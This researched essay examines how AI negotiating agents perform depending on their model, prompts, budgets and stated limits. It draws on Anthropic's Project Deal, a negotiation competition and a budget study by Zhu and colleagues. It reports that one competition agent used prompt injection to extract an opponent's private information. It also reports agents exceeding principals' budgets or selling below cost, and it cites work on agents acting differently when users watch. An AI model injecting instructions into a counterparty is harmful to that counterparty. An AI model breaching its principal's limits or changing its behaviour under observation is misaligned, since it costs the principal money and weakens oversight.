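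The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each ranking with the one the participant's agent would have given. The agents ordered 61% of the pairs of books as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded.

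The re-runs again showed that the model made more difference to an agent's results than the instructions did. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on a Swedish business news site, gives details from Anthropic's report on the experiment, which involved 201 employees. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help ensure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

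These two instructions differ in objective as well as tone, because an agent that has to look after everyone must also count other people's results. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, mentions that cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted worse trades so that every participant would get a book.

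The change in objective therefore had a small effect on the outcome, which seems to count against the idea that objectives determine terms. One possible reason is that the cooperative agent gave up little by giving way. Suppose an agent can get its principal a book worth 0.80 or another worth 0.75, and taking the second leaves the first for someone who would otherwise be disappointed. The cooperative agent takes the second and gives up 0.05. If it faces this choice in two trades out of five, it loses an average of 0.02 per trade. When one buyer and one seller haggle over a price, every dollar of generosity costs the giver a dollar, so the same two instructions might lead to much larger differences.

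Poor information could also have reduced the value of ruthlessness. An agent that insists on the book it ranks higher is right about its principal's taste 61 times in 100 and wrong 39 times. If each mistake loses as much as each correct choice gains, the agent gets only 61 − 39 = 22% of the benefit of perfect knowledge. The true figure is probably higher, because the mistakes are likely to involve books the person likes about equally. Even so, asking principals a few more questions about their taste might help more than telling the agent to bargain harder.

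### When wording did matter

Anthropic acknowledges that Project Deal's result is somewhat in tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed. The results may be compatible, because Project Deal's participants didn't write their own prompts. Claude interviewed them, and Anthropic put their answers into prompts. If some people are better than others at briefing an agent, an interviewer that draws out everyone's wishes and records them in a similar form would reduce that difference.

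A service that interviews its users could protect those who write poor prompts, while one that gives users an empty text box would leave them to rely on their own skill at writing prompts. An experiment could test this by having the same people write one prompt themselves and answer an interviewer's questions to produce another, then sending an agent with each prompt into the same market.

The largest body of evidence on wording comes from the competition that Liang and Xu cited, which included more than 180,000 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes how entrants wrote prompts for agents that then bargained over matters such as employment and rental contracts. According to Realtid, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

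This need not contradict either of Anthropic's experiments, in which aggressive instructions made no clear difference and ruthless ones helped slightly, because "ruthless" has a different meaning in each case. The book swap compared agents that served only their own principal with agents that also served others. A warm agent can be entirely selfish in this sense, asking friendly questions and thanking the other side for its patience while taking every dollar it can get. The results therefore leave open the possibility that the best brief combines a selfish objective with a warm manner.

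The subject of the talks may explain some of the remaining difference. In Project Deal, agents mostly haggled over the price of one item, so they had little else to learn from a friendly conversation. A rental contract can also cover the length of the lease, the deposit and the moving date. A landlord's agent that feels well treated, or has learned from human writing to respond as if it did, may mention that an early moving date matters more than the rent. Both sides can then gain, as the buyer and seller did by trading earlier delivery for a higher price. A renter's agent that is cold may never learn about the date. If this explanation is right, manner affects the deal by changing what the agents learn about each other's objectives, and warmth should help less when price is the only issue.

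Entrants in a competition also have a strong reason to refine their prompts, and a refined prompt may set an opening offer, a plan for concessions and a point at which to walk away, as well as a tone. If the people who wrote warm prompts were also better at setting these numbers, some of the apparent advantage of warmth would come from the numbers. Randomly assigning the tone would show how much of the advantage comes from warmth itself.

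In the competition, one agent tried to get the other side's private information through prompt injection, which means writing a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction. A hand-coded agent that reads only prices is safe from this. An agent that takes its objective from text can be vulnerable because the opponent's messages are also text, and their wording can change the deal by interfering with that objective.

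### A budget that becomes a target

Budgets test the effect of numbers in a brief more directly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and real estate. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's prompt stated a budget and told the agent to get the lowest possible price, refuse anything above the budget and avoid revealing the budget "unless necessary".

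The researchers gave the buyer's agent one of five budgets. For a product with a retail price of 100 and a wholesale cost of 60, the budgets would be as follows.

| Budget level | Budget | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | Any price up to 20% above retail |
| Retail | 100 | The full retail price |
| Middle | 80 | A price halfway between wholesale and retail |
| Wholesale | 60 | Only a deal without profit for the seller |
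| Low | 48 | No deal that covers the seller's cost |

Agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, although their instructions were otherwise identical. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the most and least favourable budgets. Part of this gap may be automatic, because an agent that obeys a budget of 80% of the retail price can only buy at a discount of at least 20%. But Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it fell within the budget, while those with smaller budgets bargained harder.

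A buyer with a higher reservation price may well pay more, as in the sealed-offer equilibrium, but a budget is not a reservation price. A buyer's reservation price is the lower of the product's value to it and the price elsewhere. If any shop sells the product for 100, the buyer should never pay more than that, whether its budget is 120 or a million. The prompt gave the agents a budget instead of a reservation price, and some of them treated the budget as their reservation price.

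Four of the nine models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, sometimes paid more than the retail price when the budget was high. This often happened after the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent disclosed the amount, the seller's agent raised its price towards it, and the buyer's agent accepted. The words "unless necessary" in the prompt may have contributed, because a cooperative model could easily treat a direct question as making an answer necessary.

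A principal can avoid this problem by stating three separate numbers: the most the deal is worth, the price available elsewhere and the price to aim for. "I have $1,200" gives none of these, while "another shop sells it for $1,000, so don't pay more than that, and try for $850" gives all three and is still short. The agent can also tell the seller about the other shop's price without revealing the principal's budget.

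### Numbers that agents ignore

Language models don't always obey even a clear numerical limit. Zhu and colleagues counted how often buyers broke their instructions by accepting prices above their budget, and how often sellers did so by accepting prices below their cost.

| Model | Buyer exceeded the budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
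| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

A model that keeps to one kind of limit may keep to another less reliably. o4-mini buyers exceeded their budgets about eight times as often as GPT-4o-mini buyers, but o4-mini sellers made the fewest sales at a loss. Another model, GPT-4o, judged from the conversation whether the two sides had agreed, so the lowest rates may partly reflect errors in that judgement.

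Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, so the averages understate the risk for people on tight budgets. When the buyer's budget was below wholesale cost, sellers running on Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of cases, and even o4-mini did so occasionally. These talks should have ended without a deal, but the agents may have treated failure to agree as worse than it was.

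These models are old by current standards, but agents also took forbidden losses in Bergemann and colleagues' later tests. A principal who can't tolerate a single breach therefore needs a check in code as well as a stated limit.

Weaker buyers with small budgets often made the opposite mistake. They kept asking for discounts after the seller had named a firm minimum, until they ran out of the 30 permitted rounds. Their prompt included a rule to reject any offer above the budget, but no rule for when to stop bargaining. An instruction like "if the seller confirms a minimum above your budget, end the talks" would supply one. It would also give the seller a reason to claim a false minimum, so a principal might want the agent to make one last offer before it leaves.

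### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much people lose when their agent is weaker than the other side's. They used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline and replaced one copy with GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison covers 39 cases in which all of these pairings reached a deal.

With a weaker agent, buyers paid 1% to 2% more and sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average baseline price was about $1.4 million, so expensive real estate must dominate these figures. They also understate the harm to sellers, because they measure the change in price rather than in the seller's gain. In the running example, a 14% fall takes the price from 70 to about 60, which cuts the seller's gain by a third, from 30 to about 20.

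The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did in this study. Changing the buyer's model altered the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Project Deal found nearly equal effects for buyers and sellers, so this imbalance may be specific to the older models or to haggling down from a known retail price.

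In Liang and Xu's experiment, stated patience explained 90% of the variation that the design produced, but their prompts gave every model explicit numbers for patience. Anthropic's participants gave far less precise instructions. When instructions don't specify the opening offer, the target or the rate of concession, the model has to choose them, and such choices can differ widely, as the ruby's two asking prices show.

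This suggests that how much the model matters relative to the instructions depends partly on how much the instructions specify. "Lowball at first" lets Opus and Haiku pick different offers, while "Open at $40, then raise your offer by $5 at a time and stop at $60" leaves them much less to decide, so the gap between the models should shrink. A stronger model would still have advantages, such as noticing a better seller or a trade that the instructions didn't anticipate. But an opponent that recognises a fixed pattern can wait for the $60 offer.

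An experiment could separate these effects by having two agents sell the same item with an asking price of either $60 or $80 and either a friendly or an aggressive brief, testing each combination on both a weak and a strong model. If the distinction between numbers and manner is sound, the asking price should make the largest difference, and the brief's tone should matter mainly when it leads the agent to change an offer, reveal information or lose a deal. Existing studies support the prediction about asking price better than the one about tone.

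### What companies put in the brief

A company may give its agent a written brief instead of a formula for discounting, as Microsoft did in a recent trade of US government bonds with Bank of New York Mellon (BNY). The two companies let their agents negotiate the trade, which they called the first of its kind. According to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent a description of the limits within which a trade would be satisfactory. BNY's system controlled which agents could take part and let both sides confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way. People approved the deal after the agents agreed on a price.

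Boundaries are easy to state and check, and the approval step protects against a breach. But boundaries don't tell an agent which of two satisfactory deals is better. If a buyer's agent is told only that any price up to 80 is satisfactory, it has no reason to refuse 80 in the hope of 65, and it may stop bargaining as soon as an offer falls within the range, as the buyers with large budgets did. This limitation matters less for government bonds, whose market prices are widely known, than for a supply contract with no public price.

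A purchasing department could add a fallback rule to such a range, much as Liu's simulated patient, Ethan, did for his hospital bill. The agent might sign a supply contract on its own at a price up to 70, ask a manager about prices between 70 and 80, and turn to another supplier if the price stays above 80. These instructions contain no discount factor, so how quickly the agent concedes depends largely on its own habits.

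Requiring the manager's approval can also make the limit of 70 more credible, unless the supplier learns that the manager always agrees. Agents may also bargain differently when people watch the talks. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how the user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiation, whereas the agents in Project Deal worked alone.

Anthropic is consulting law firms about how its agents should represent people, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Realtid summarises. One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and its rules. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during talks, and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The Project Swap report suggests that agents may need certificates like those of human brokers, and a test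 of whether they have understood their clients. The book rankings are a simple version of such a test, but the certifier would have to decide whether 61% is high enough to pass.
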